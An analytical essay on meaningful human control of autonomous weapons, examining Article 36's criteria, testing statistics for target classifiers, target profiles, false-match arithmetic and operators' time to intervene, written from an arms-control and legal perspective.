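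No army will fire 30,000 missiles to test one model. It can test far more cheaply by flying the missile's camera over vehicles without launching anything, or by running the program on recorded and simulated scenes. Even these tests have limits. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure, and that is for ordinary software that a computer can run repeatedly.

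The acceptable error rate depends on how many objects the weapon will examine. If it mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for targets and examines 200 of them during an attack, the chance of at least one mistake is about 87%, assuming the errors are independent. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 2%. The difference between the two rates may not matter over an empty stretch of sea.

All these figures rest on two assumptions that a weapons test can easily violate. The first is that the trials are independent. Thirty passes over each of ten lorries on one sunny afternoon are not 300 independent trials. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns of the same error in document recognition, where testers who count invoices from one supplier's template as independent trials can materially understate their uncertainty.

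The other assumption is that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions in which people will use the weapon. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) makes this a requirement for testing AI systems and notes that existing test cases often do not match the distribution of conditions expected in use. Suppose the classifier fails on one vehicle in 1,000 in clear air and on one in five in smoke. It would have a 74% chance of completing 300 clear-air trials without a mistake. At a front where three in ten vehicles are in smoke, it would fail on about 6% of all vehicles, six times the rate that the clear-air trials seemed to rule out.

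Repeated attempts also make a passed test weaker evidence of reliability. If a company submits ten successive versions, each of which fails 1% of the time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will get through 300 trials without a failure. An official who sees only the successful test will overestimate the weapon's reliability.

### Article 36's questions for weapon reviewers

In a November 2017 paper on weapon reviews, Article 36 turned the elements into questions for reviewers. For this element, it said reviewers should ask whether the technology is sufficiently predictable, reliable and transparent in the components that identify, select and apply force to targets. They should examine performance against the design specification, testing and technical validation, and the instruction and training of operators. They should also ask how transparent the weapon's process is for distinguishing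 targets from other objects.

Limiting the question to those components is sensible, because an opaque program that regulates the engine barely reduces anyone's control. Article 36 also asks for performance data from "sufficiently realistic conditions" and for attention to anything that might make a weapon recognise targets less reliably in different operational contexts. The smoke example shows why reviewers need both. Like the 2016 papers, this one sets no figure.

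Leaving out a universal figure is reasonable. Article 36 observes that its tests interact, so a weapon with broad target profiles may need a smaller area and a shorter time of operation. The acceptable failure rate must also depend on the circumstances, especially the number of civilian vehicles nearby. A reviewer could still set a limit for a particular use, such as the expected number of mistaken strikes per attack, and work back to the failure rate and number of trials required, but the 2017 questions do not cover these steps.

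Article 36 also wants a new review when the software changes, or when someone connects existing parts in a new way, such as an armed drone that starts to take its targets from a separate computer. The 300 trials are statistical evidence only about the old version. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objects that every corrected error and added feature can alter a complex system's behaviour in ways that only further extensive testing will uncover, and that no military can afford this for systems under continual upgrade. If this is right, a strict reading of Article 36's demand would stop either the upgrades or the use of the weapon. An army could instead retest only the functions that the change might affect, but with a learned program it is hard to know which these are.

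### UNIDIR's study and American testing rules

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study, Holland Michel (2020) took up the question that Article 36 had left open, asking what level of predictability and understandability is appropriate for an AI weapon in a given instance of use, and how anyone could assure it. *Mystery Machines* (UNIDIR, 2020), the study's press release, acknowledges that it was not clear enough how to measure and enforce such thresholds. The study suggests steps that policy groups, armed forces and technical communities could take. At an event alongside the Geneva talks in September 2021, UNIDIR (2021) again raised the questions of what "sufficient" predictability is and how to measure it.

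The United States has gone further on method. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs the operational testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems and divides the data into four sets. Developers train the program on one set, tune it on another and share a third with the testers. The testers keep a fourth, independent set to themselves. This set may not contain any examples from the other three. It must represent operational conditions and include examples unlike the training data, to show how robust the program is when conditions change. The manual also provides for this set to grow over time.

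Withholding the test data keeps developers from adjusting a program until it passes a test they know, which they can do without meaning to cheat. Adding unfamiliar examples only partly addresses distribution shift, because testers can include only the differences they have thought of. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers programs that learn by trial and error and divides their interaction with their surroundings into five components, each of which can change separately. Strong performance under one kind of change does not establish robustness under another. None of the studies selected for comparison in the paper tested a change in how the program observes its surroundings. Mud on a munition's lens would be such a change.

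The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, because it is the most mature area. It therefore covers the image classifier. Retraining the classifier on the same data may produce a different program, and under the manual, testers must take this into account. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, or to generative AI. The department intends to extend it to both once test procedures for them mature.

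Officials set performance requirements separately for each system, and training continues until the program meets them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often "subjective, untestable, or poorly defined". It also acknowledges that when a system has components whose workings nobody can inspect, its performance in untested scenarios is unknown.

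The guidebook, which is advisory, recommends adversarial testing, tests of failure paths and runtime assurance. In runtime assurance, a modern form of graceful degradation, a simpler program monitors the complicated one during operation and takes over if the complicated one exceeds set limits. For the munition, the monitor might detect that the camera's images no longer resemble the training data and prevent a strike. The monitor would have to run quickly on a small computer, and the army would have to test it too, in conditions that are by definition unfamiliar.

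The statistics are harder to apply to the newest systems. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see whether they suit agentic AI, meaning systems that choose their own steps and tools to pursue a goal. They identified eight assumptions behind established methods and concluded that agentic systems weaken all eight. One is that the system in use is the same as the one tested, but an agent that stores memories from earlier work changes from one week to the next, even if nobody has announced a change. Another is that behaviour is repeatable, but small variations can build up when each output becomes the next input.

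Richard and colleagues excluded classical machine learning, and many of the command systems they have in mind advise people rather than carry out strikes. Their results therefore bear only indirectly on an image classifier in a munition, because a commander may rely on such agents for her picture of the situation when she launches the munition. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched one of these agents, "Agent Network", which presents commanders with options, and promised it would undergo "rigorous testing". Richard and colleagues find that the evidence cannot support broad claims about how such systems will behave. They think narrower claims, such as those limited to a defined range of missions, could be supported if the methods mature, and they want defined conditions under which the evidence is no longer valid.

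### Whether the operator can explain the weapon

Roff and Moyes described transparency as a dialogue in which users should be able to ask the system about the goals, subgoals and reasoning behind its actions. The interface should suit "the practical user" rather than an ideal user in a lab. This fits a planning program at headquarters better than a missile, whose goals don't need questioning and which leaves less than a minute to ask about them.

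In the podcast *Predictability & understanding technology* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), Moyes proposed a more practical test. He said that users should be able to explain, before they use a weapon, which external conditions will trigger it to apply force, but need not understand the computer code. He compared this to European data-protection rules, which he said give a person subject to an automated decision the right to a meaningful explanation of it.

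A soldier who lays a mine can easily say what will trigger it, but the operator of a weapon with a learned classifier may be able to say only that it strikes things that look like tanks, which doesn't specify what the program will classify as a tank. Moyes thought such learned target profiles might be an unacceptable basis for a weapon, and Elizabeth Minor, his colleague at Article 36, spoke of prohibiting them. Moyes called a weapon that changes its own target profiles after activation "straightforwardly unacceptable", since no one could have described the new profiles beforehand.

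One can object that a well-tested classifier may hit fewer buses than a simple heat sensor that everybody understands, in which case a rule requiring weapons to be explainable would forbid the better weapon and permit the worse one. A good reply is that a test record covers only the conditions sampled, while a commander who knows that a sensor responds to hot engines can work out that a bus is in danger, even in a town where nobody has tested the weapon. This reply is weaker when the weapon is used in conditions similar to its trials. For a weapon used only against warships on the open sea, a long and accurate test record may be more useful than an explanation, so I doubt that the reply supports a prohibition everywhere.

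American practice does not yet settle how much explanation is enough. Under the manual, testers evaluate interpretability, "the degree to which decisions made by the model can be interpreted by humans". That definition covers both an engineer who has a week to study the logs and a corporal who has four seconds, though Roff and Moyes clearly meant someone in the corporal's position. The Department of Defense says in its guidebook that its models and measures for how people and autonomous systems work together are not yet comprehensive or mature. Richard and colleagues report that opacity, adaptation and delegation all weaken an operator's understanding of what an agentic system is doing, but they left the assessment of human supervision to later work.

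### How far each property is assessable

| Property | Observable | Method | Threshold | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Agreement between forecast and behaviour | Possible, but no common one | None | Weapon reviewers, in principle |
| Reliability | Failures per trial in stated conditions; what happens after a failure | Repeated trials, tests of failure paths | Set separately for each weapon, if at all | Official test agencies, in the United States |
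| Transparency | Whether users can say what triggers the weapon | Questioning users, but no common procedure | None | Weapon reviewers, in principle |

Reliability comes closest to being assessable. Trials can measure a weapon's failure rate, and American test agencies are responsible for running them. The main weakness is the threshold for an acceptable failure rate, which Article 36 leaves to states and the Pentagon leaves to each programme. A published limit for a stated use would fill this gap if it specified the conditions as well as the rate. Safe failure would need a separate rule, which could be a yes-or-no test, such as whether the weapon is harmless an hour after it loses contact.

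Armies could already build a test of predictability. Testers could show trained operators scenes that the developers have never seen and ask them to write down what the weapon will do in each. The testers would then run the weapon and count the wrong forecasts. The 3/*n* rule would apply to these errors as it does to any other failure, and again only under the conditions sampled. Even after a good score, a commander would need information about a particular town to predict the weapon's effects there.

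The same exercise would expose an operator who can recite an explanation but cannot use it. Missing such operators is the main danger in judging transparency by interview. However, a reviewer could not tell from the exercise whether a correct forecast came from understanding or from habit. If Article 36 wants operators to have understanding because it still works in unfamiliar surroundings, the most important scenes are those least like the ones in the operator's training.

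## Accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings

An operator who forecasts a weapon's behaviour perfectly on the test range can still send it down a road full of buses if nobody has told her about the buses. Article 36's 2016 list therefore goes on from the technology to what the user knows. Roff and Moyes regard a weapon as a tool that turns its user's intention into an outcome in a particular place. To foresee the outcome, she has to know what she is trying to achieve, how the tool works and what is in the place. Article 36 had divided the same matter differently in April 2013:

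| April 2013 | April 2016 |
|---|---|
| The aims of the mission | The outcome sought, including consequences to avoid |
| Why a specific object has come up as a target | What types of object the weapon will treat as targets |
| The weapon's immediate and longer-term effects there | How the weapon applies force |
| The target area | The context of use, including civilians and civilian objects |

Suppose a commander wants to stop a column of armoured vehicles at a bridge without destroying the bridge, because a town gets its food across it. Both are part of her aim, and whether she can achieve both depends partly on the weapon. A heavy explosive warhead spreads blast and fragments over a wide area, while an explosively formed projectile, a slug of metal that the charge drives into a single object, does much narrower damage. Article 36 uses this contrast to show what a user must know about a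 weapon besides its targets. The commander also needs to know about the surroundings, including who else is on the bridge.

Usually no single person has all of this information at the outset. The engineer who tested the sensor knows what triggers it, an intelligence officer knows the traffic, and the commander knows the aim. Article 36 accepts that the information may come from a wider system of people and machines, but wants all three kinds of understanding combined before anyone judges the attack. An army could therefore have every relevant fact on file and still fall short if nobody put the facts together before the launch.

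Neither of the 2016 papers explicitly mentions longer-term effects. An unexploded shell that a farmer later ploughs up could count as a consequence to avoid, but a user working from the 2016 wording could easily forget it.

The wording also leaves unclear whether the element requires accuracy or confidence. It asks for *accurate* information, but at the end of their briefing Roff and Moyes ask for "sufficient confidence" in the information. The two can differ, since a commander may be entirely confident in a three-day-old photograph of a road that is no longer empty, or doubt a report that is correct. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that confidence depends on how close the source is, how often it has been right and what people think of the system behind it, and that overconfidence in a system can bias judgement. One can check accuracy only afterwards, so the most anyone can ask of a commander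 at the time of the attack is well-founded confidence. A rule would have to specify which of the two it requires.

### Target profiles and what else fits them

A person using a rifle or an ordinary bomb decides where and when force will strike, whereas a person using a mine or a sensor-fused shell decides only what kind of thing it will strike, and its sensors determine the place and time. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019) builds on this difference. Unlike someone aiming a rifle, the designer of a mine has to describe the target in terms that a sensor can register, such as weight. Certain torpedoes respond to sound, and certain anti-missile systems to a radar signature.

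The things that fit a weapon's target profile are rarely exactly the things the user wants to hit. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under a pressure of more than 10 kg, so soldiers, most children and many dogs can set it off. An anti-vehicle mine that needs more than 150 kg has a narrower profile, but a hay cart can still set it off.

The sensor-fused weapon has the same problem with engine heat. In Article 36's example, a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could match the profile as well as a tank. The designers can add conditions, such as a certain shape or size, which will exclude most of the buses but also some tanks, for instance those with branches over the hull. Article 36 describes this as a trade-off, since a weapon with a narrow profile misses genuine targets, while one with a crude profile hits other things and so needs stricter limits on where people use it. An army whose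 enemy is good at hiding will presumably prefer a crude profile.

A profile also describes a kind of object but not its legal status, which can change while the object looks the same. An armoured ambulance, for example, may have the same hull and engine as a troop carrier and fit the profile just as well, yet the law protects the ambulance. Even a sensor that never confused a bus with a tank would not solve this problem.

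When a target profile is built by machine learning, it is harder to tell which objects other than the intended targets will match it. Moyes (2019) wanted to prohibit systems too complex for meaningful control, and he considered a learned profile whose actual characteristics commanders do not know to be one factor that could put a weapon in this class. To find out whether buses are at risk from such a weapon, a commander depends on someone having tested the program on a great many buses and counted the matches.

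In May 2014, Article 36 reported that neither the makers of sensor-fused weapons nor the states that fielded them had published which civilian objects might match the weapons' target profiles, or what tests they had run to find out. Article 36 said this made it hard to accept claims that armed forces were fully implementing existing law. States have one respectable reason for not publishing this information, because an enemy who knows the profile can disguise his tanks to avoid matching it. The element requires only that the commander has the information, so a state can meet it while keeping the information from the public, but outsiders must then take the state's word for it.

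### The reason for striking a particular object

The 2016 element no longer requires information on why a specific object has come up as a target. A commander may have good reason to think that vehicles with hot engines in a certain valley belong to the enemy, without knowing anything about the particular vehicle the weapon will find there.

The lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives a reason to think that the law still requires the more specific knowledge. He divides the duty to verify a target, under article 57 of Additional Protocol I, into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and identifying the actual object. The duty concerns the person or thing that the weapon will attack, so in his view it is not complete until someone or something has identified that target. The user therefore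 cannot fulfil it completely when she activates the weapon. Sari reads the ICRC's 2026 paper as suggesting instead that she must fulfil it completely before launch.

If Sari is right, the problem also affects proportionality. That rule applies only to attacks directed against military objectives, so the user must first verify that the target is one. A user who cannot finish verifying this at activation cannot finish the proportionality assessment then either. Article 36's 2016 paper assumes that someone who understands the aim, the weapon and the surroundings can assess the likely outcomes and so judge whether the attack is lawful. On Sari's account, that person still could not complete the judgement at activation.

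Article 57 requires only feasible precautions, but these include choosing means that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. So it is not enough for a government to reply that nothing more was feasible after launch. If the commander could have sent a drone with a camera and an operator down the same road, she made further precautions impossible by her choice of weapon.

Sari also gives some reasons to think that the missing item often matters less than it seems. Armed forces narrow down potential targets in stages, and people have already settled on the kind of target by the time a weapon compares a heat pattern with its profile. If surveillance of a valley has shown only enemy armour all morning, people have already done nearly all of the selecting. Not knowing why the weapon picked one hot engine over another then matters little to a commander, though it would matter a great deal on a motorway.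 The last comparison is also likely to rest on the poorest information because, as Sari notes, a weapon's onboard capabilities fall far short of the processing power at a headquarters.

### Area, time and the number of false matches

Article 36 named four factors in April 2015: time, area, the breadth of the profile and the number of matching objects nearby. An illustrative calculation using only invented figures shows how they combine.

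Let an area contain 2 civilian vehicles per square kilometre when the weapon starts to search (*d*), and let 0.1 new ones per square kilometre arrive each minute (*r*). Of all these vehicles, 2% fit the target profile (*q*). If the weapon searches *A* square kilometres for *t* minutes, the expected number of false matches is

*E* = *q* × *A* × (*d* + *r* × *t*)

For one square kilometre and 5 minutes, this is 0.02 × 1 × (2 + 0.5) = 0.05. For 25 square kilometres and an hour, it is 0.02 × 25 × (2 + 6) = 4.

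| Area | 5 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 25 km² | 1.25 | 4 |

If false matches are independent, the chance of at least one is about 5% in the smallest case and 98% in the largest. Multiplying the area by 25 also multiplies the number of false matches by 25, but multiplying the duration by 12 only about triples it, because the vehicles there at the start count only once. With these figures, a commander who had to reduce either the area or the duration would do better to reduce the area. Time would matter much more on a motorway, where few vehicles stand still and many pass through.

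Article 36 qualified this in 2016, noting that sea, air and land differ in complexity and that a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small piece of land. If both traffic figures are 2,000 times smaller at sea, the formula gives 0.008 expected false matches for a weapon searching 100 square kilometres for an hour, fewer than for one searching a single square kilometre of the original land for five minutes.

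Article 36 holds that, in equally complex surroundings, greater area and greater time "necessarily mean reduced control". This seems slightly too strong. It argues that, over a longer time, people and objects may come and go in ways nobody could anticipate, and the commander's intentions may change after the attack begins. Both reasons assume that she is not watching or cannot act on what she sees. They apply fully to a mine or a munition that has lost contact, but less to a gun whose operator watches the whole area and can hold fire until a passing bus has gone, because an extra ten minutes may help her.

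### Who knows the inputs, and how many matches are too many

The commander needs all three inputs, and they come from different people. The maker or a test agency has to supply the matching share, which holds only for the mix of vehicles on which it was measured. A share measured on a motorway will be wrong for a farming district at harvest time, when half the traffic may be tractors. Someone also has to have counted the vehicles and watched the roads, and the war changes the traffic because people who hear shelling get into their cars, often all at once and on the same road.

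Errors in the commander's estimates multiply. If twice as many vehicles are present as she thought and twice as many arrive, the total doubles. If the share of them that match is also twice her estimate, she should expect four times as many false matches.

The result is also a number of matches rather than deaths. A weapon with one warhead can hit only one of four matches. That match might be a parked tractor or a full school bus, and either counts as one match in the formula.

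Even with perfect inputs, someone would still have to decide how many false matches are too many. In 2013 Article 36 asked states whether they may deploy a weapon knowing that it will wrongly identify a certain percentage of objects as valid targets. The four expected buses raise a question of distinction, because the weapon would be striking the buses themselves. They cannot be weighed against the value of the tanks under the rule of proportionality, which concerns incidental harm from attacks on military objectives. The Protocol gives no permitted rate of error for distinction, and Article 36 did not propose one. The rate can hardly be zero, because soldiers who aim their own rifles also mistake civilians for fighters, and a zero rate would stop any army from firing at all. It also cannot simply be whatever rate the weapon achieves.

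### A group of vehicles that spreads out

Article 36 raised a similar question about a group of fighting vehicles that spreads over a wider and wider area. The commander knows less and less about the area, and Article 36 asked at what point she knows too little for a legal assessment to be reasonable.

In an example using the invented figures, there are ten tanks and the weapon strikes everything that matches its target profile. If the tanks are all within one square kilometre and the search lasts 5 minutes, about 0.5% of matches are false. If they are spread over 25 square kilometres, the share rises to about 11%, and if the search of that larger area lasts an hour, it rises to about 29%. The share rises even though the weapon, its target profile and the enemy are the same in all three cases.

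These proportions change gradually, so they do not show when one attack becomes several. Moyes thought the underlying question was what can reasonably count as a "specific military objective", and he found no answer in the law. General knowledge about the profile and the area may be enough if the whole group is the objective, but if each tank is a separate objective, the commander needs something close to the item that Article 36 dropped in 2016. Roff and Moyes add that it is harder for her to learn about the specific surroundings of each strike when the targets are far apart. Better surveillance can offset this, so a distance limit alone would be a crude substitute for a rule about knowledge, though it would be much easier to apply.

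### Suchman's objection to specifying the situation in advance

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, gives reasons to doubt that any set of specifications could describe a weapon's surroundings well enough. Situational awareness is a military term for understanding one's surroundings, including their political, cultural and economic aspects. Suchman argues that the law of war presupposes this ability but does not and cannot spell it out. A soldier who follows a rule always has to work out how it applies to her situation. Additional Protocol I, for instance, essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, which leaves the soldier to recognise one. A machine, however, acts only on conditions that its designers have specified unambiguously. Suchman concludes that nobody can translate the principle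 of distinction into code, and that states should prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

Her argument is about machines, but it also affects how useful information is to the user. A commander who sets a profile, an area and a time limit specifies conditions in advance, much as a programmer does. The commander may know that farmers in the valley tow wrecked army lorries home for scrap, and she would recognise such a tow at once if she saw it, but the weapon has no setting for it. She can use her knowledge only by tightening the area or the time limit, or by not launching. Better information about the surroundings therefore improves control only as far as she can act on it through the weapon's settings or the decision to launch.

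Suchman limited her argument to human targets, including vehicles and buildings with people in them. She excluded defensive weapons that react to unambiguous signals from an uninhabited device, such as an incoming missile. Her claim that artificial intelligence had made no progress on situational awareness dates from April 2016 and should carry little weight today. She also argued that machine learning would not help, because learning programs depend on data in specified formats. That argument is weaker now that single models work with pictures, speech and text together. Her observation that opponents work hard to defeat any assumption about how they will behave still holds, and this is as much a problem for the commander's estimates as for the program.

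Suchman also concedes that people find the same judgement increasingly hard, because fighters often wear no uniform, networks deliver more noise along with more data, and automation leaves less time to think. An argument about the nature of rules cannot establish how often soldiers do better than a profile in these conditions, which is an empirical question.

### What a weapon review can find out

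Article 36's November 2017 questions for weapon reviewers also cover this element. Reviewers should ask which military objects fall within the target profile, which other objects and persons do, and how well this has been tested. They should ask whether the area and time of operation can be limited enough for a commander to evaluate the particular strikes that may follow, and whether circumstances might change so that a strike would become ineffective, undesirable or illegal. They should also consider whether the weapon's physical effects are appropriate when nobody knows exactly where and when it will use force. For example, a large blast may be tolerable on a bare ridge but much harder to accept if the strike could come in any of forty streets.

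A reviewer in a ministry, perhaps working years before the attack, can have testers drive tractors past the sensor but cannot know what traffic there will be where the weapon is eventually used. The questions partly allow for this because they are about whether the area and time "can be" sufficiently constrained. A munition with no adjustable search area would do badly on that question, while one with an adjustable area would do well even if every commander later set it to the maximum.

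The review therefore has to give the commander information about how the weapon performed. A reviewer could supply a table, like the printed ones gunners already use to relate range to elevation. It would show the share of buses, tractors and lorries that matched the profile in tests, and the largest area and longest time permitted for a given density of traffic. The Pentagon's testers already keep an independent dataset that must represent operational conditions. If it contained enough civilian vehicles, they could use it to count false matches. Small samples would make the results less reliable, especially for rare vehicles such as ambulances.

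### Whether anyone can assess this element

Knowledge of the target profile is the easiest part of this element to assess. Testers can run the sensor past each type of civilian object and record what share matches the profile. Weapon reviewers are the obvious people to judge the result, and the only thing missing is a threshold to judge it against. An assessor can also check whether a commander wrote down her aim before launch, including what she wanted to avoid, but can hardly check whether she understood it well enough.

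The commander's knowledge of the surroundings is the hardest part to assess, because Article 36 did not say how much information is enough, and in practice she judges her own knowledge. An army could still test it in an exercise. An umpire would place a known number of civilian vehicles in a valley and ask each commander, before she launches the weapon, how many there are and how many will match the target profile. The army might require estimates within a factor of two in nine exercises out of ten. Good results would show that its commanders can usually learn enough about such a valley in the time they have, but not that a particular commander knew enough about a real one. Traffic there may have changed since she last looked, so the army would also need a limit on how old her information may be.

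## Timely human judgement, action and intervention

The third element on Article 36's list has two requirements. A person must judge the attack and start it before the information behind that judgement goes out of date, and someone must be able to stop or change the attack afterwards. A weapon can meet one requirement without the other. A commander may decide carefully, using current information, to fire a sensor-fused shell, but nobody can call it back. An operator may be able to switch off a sentry gun that switches itself on when it detects movement, but nobody decided to start the attack.

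### From a "positive action" to a potential for intervention

The April 2013 list required only that a human operator start the attack by a positive action. Below the list in the same paper, Article 36 wrote that control ceases to be meaningful if a weapon carries out several attacks that each need "specific timely consideration" of the target, the context and the effects. It called for a new human decision before each attack, but did not yet ask for a way to stop one.

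| Text | Starting the attack | After the start |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013, Article 36 | Positive action by an operator | No requirement |
| November 2013 and May 2014, Article 36's memoranda | Little time between setting the target area and the attack | The commander should be able to suspend or cancel |
| April 2016, Roff and Moyes | A person starts it while the information is still relevant | Some means of intervention by a system, a process or a person |
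| April 2016, Article 36 | A person judges, then activates the weapon | Intervention "may be necessary" if the weapon operates for longer |
| November 2017, Article 36 | No question under this heading | Can a commander deactivate the weapon or change its settings? |

Article 36's memorandum of November 2013 introduced the idea of stopping an attack. It said that in a small, fixed area and a short time window, a commander should have the information to "suspend or cancel" an attack if necessary. But it also describes a sensor-fused weapon over which the commander has no further control once she has set the target area. The two passages are compatible only if she cancels before firing. A gunner cannot recall an artillery shell either, and the law of war does not prohibit artillery for that reason. Little is likely to change in the half-minute that a shell is in the air.

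Where a weapon is used matters as well as its flight time. In Afghanistan, the rules of engagement required a person to monitor each Brimstone missile until impact, which is much more than anyone requires for a shell. Article 36 (2014) reports that this requirement led to additional mechanisms for human oversight of the final choice of target.

In 2016 Moyes added the word "judgement" to this element. The list he wrote with Roff requires "timely human action", which an operator could satisfy by pressing the button at every prompt. Their explanation mentions judgement, so the two papers differ more in wording than in substance, but a government that copied only the list he wrote with Roff would get a weaker rule than if it copied Moyes's.

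Moyes's paper is the more cautious of the two on intervention. It says only that a means of intervention "may be necessary" for a system that operates for longer. Yet its legal section cites article 57 of Additional Protocol I for the view that there should be a capacity to cancel or suspend an attack, with no exception for short attacks. The two passages can be reconciled, because the duty in article 57 arises only once it becomes clear that something is wrong with the attack, and a shell's flight is too short for that to become clear. But a munition that circles over a town for two hours leaves enough time, so "may" is too weak for such a weapon.

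A rule could join the two requirements by limiting how old the commander's information may be when the weapon strikes. Suppose a picture of a road is reliable for 30 minutes and is 10 minutes old when she launches the weapon. The weapon may then search unsupervised for 20 minutes. After that it must stop, unless someone has looked at the road again and can still call it off. Intervention would therefore be compulsory after a set time. Someone would still have to decide how long a picture stays reliable, which might be hours on the open sea and a few minutes in a market street.

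### Whether a machine can do the intervening

Roff and Moyes ask for "some feature for timely intervention", which may come from "another system, process, or human", even in systems that work faster than people can. They allow "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to hours or days, depending on the technology, the context (including how much harm the weapon might do by mistake) and the structures of accountability. A picosecond is a trillionth of a second, and a person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a light, so only a machine could intervene at the short end of this range.

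Whether a monitoring program that stops an attack still counts as human control depends on the reason for stopping. If a munition's camera fails, the program can disarm the munition. An engineer foresaw that failure and chose the response, so no human needs to act at that moment. But if the camera works and the crews of the armoured vehicles below have climbed out to surrender, or villagers are climbing on an abandoned tank, the program can respond only if someone designed it in advance to recognise such a scene. Article 57's duty to cancel an attack covers anything that becomes clear while the attack is under way, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Moyes argues that programming this kind of legal judgement into a machine abandons human legal agency, and adding a second machine doesn't remove that objection.

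Read literally, the briefing would therefore accept a weapon in which one program fires and another checks it, with no person involved after launch. Such a weapon may be safe, but people would control only its launch. Roff and Moyes probably did not intend this, since a few lines later they stress that people must be able to act and to intervene. On a generous reading, machines may deal with malfunctions while people keep the power to call off an attack that has become wrong. A treaty drafter could easily write that distinction down, and would need to, because a government that wants to sell a fast weapon would prefer the literal reading.

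People could also exercise control in advance. *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (2023), a position paper from the Dutch applied-research institute TNO, considers saturation attacks, in which more missiles arrive at once than people can deal with. It argues that for such attacks people can exercise control "before-the-loop" by giving the machine a model of their moral values that it can interpret. The paper acknowledges that this approach is still under heavy research. If it worked, it would strengthen the judgement made beforehand but would not provide human intervention, because the people whose values the machine used would not have seen the attack.

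### Forty seconds and six targets

Armed forces already use automatic modes in air and missile defence for this reason. According to Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, people supervise these modes, which prevent simultaneous threats from overwhelming ships and bases. A time budget using only invented figures illustrates how much supervision one person can provide.

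An operator oversees several munitions. Each has found a target and will hit it in 40 seconds (*T*). The picture's journey to her screen and her command's journey back take 2 seconds together (*d*), and she needs 15 seconds to judge one target (*j*). If all the munitions find their targets at the same moment, the number she can review is

*n* = (*T* − *d*) / *j* = 38 / 15 ≈ 2.5

She can complete two reviews. Six would take her 92 seconds, and by then the last four munitions would have struck targets she had not judged.

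| Change to the budget | Targets one operator can review |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| No link delay at all | 2 |
| The munition cannot turn away in its last 10 seconds | 1 |
| 6 seconds per judgement instead of 15 | 6 |

A faster link makes little difference, because judging takes nearly all the time. A munition that commits to a target early makes the problem much worse. Three operators could cover all six targets, two each, if the army can spare them and the targets can be divided among them without delay. Having one operator judge faster needs the fewest resources but is the most suspect solution, because six seconds may be enough to recognise a warship on an empty sea but is hardly enough to notice that a lorry belongs to a civilian.

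The army can also spread the work over time. If the munitions find their targets at least 15 seconds apart, one operator can keep up with any number of them until she tires. A limit on how many weapons a person may supervise should therefore depend on how many can need a decision at the same time. The time budget overestimates how much an operator can handle, because it leaves out the time needed to turn from one scene to the next or take a second look.

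### What the weapon does when nobody answers

The designers must also decide what happens to the four targets that the operator did not reach. The munitions can strike unless she objects, or break off unless she approves. In the first design, overload produces strikes that nobody has judged. In the second, it wastes munitions, which an army hunting lorries can tolerate, but a ship facing six missiles may sink if its guns wait for approval. Both designs offer a "potential for timely intervention" in the sense that the operator could have stopped any one of the six strikes, though not all of them. The wording of the element does not distinguish between being able to stop any one strike and being able to stop them all.

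Losing the radio link has the same effect as a delay longer than the flight. An enemy can jam the link, often just when the operator most needs it. How much human control remains depends on what the weapon does next. If the operator has marked a particular tank and the link fails five seconds before impact, a person has just judged that target, and only the last chance to call off the strike is lost. If instead the munition has ten minutes of fuel left and begins to search for its own target, the only human judgement behind the strike was made at launch, about the target profile, area and time. The remotely operated weapon has then become an autonomous one under the ICRC's definition.

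In the case of the marked tank, the tracking software can switch from the tank to a bus that passes in front of it, and with the link down nobody can correct the mistake. This risk grows with the distance still to fly, so an army might allow a munition to finish an approved strike if it loses contact in the last few seconds, but require it to break off if it loses contact earlier.

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, argue that people can keep some control over a machine without a connection to it if they define in advance how it may act and under what conditions. That is reasonable, but it means the commander has to judge the attack at launch as if no one will be able to intervene later. She may count an operator's ability to intervene as an extra safeguard, but it cannot justify an attack that would otherwise be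 too risky unless the weapon disarms itself when that ability is lost.

### People who are present but do not judge

The operator may not use her 15 seconds well. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its reliability justifies, can reduce an operator's approval to a formality even when she has time to think.

In 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles hit friendly aircraft in two separate accidents, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures. The system's automated tracking and its means of telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles both failed, and established practice favoured the automated settings. That practice was an organisational problem rather than a lapse by one operator. If an organisation treats the machine's answer as the normal one,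 a soldier who wants to disagree has only a few seconds to justify herself.

Horowitz and Kahn also ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's armed forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they did ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI program and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

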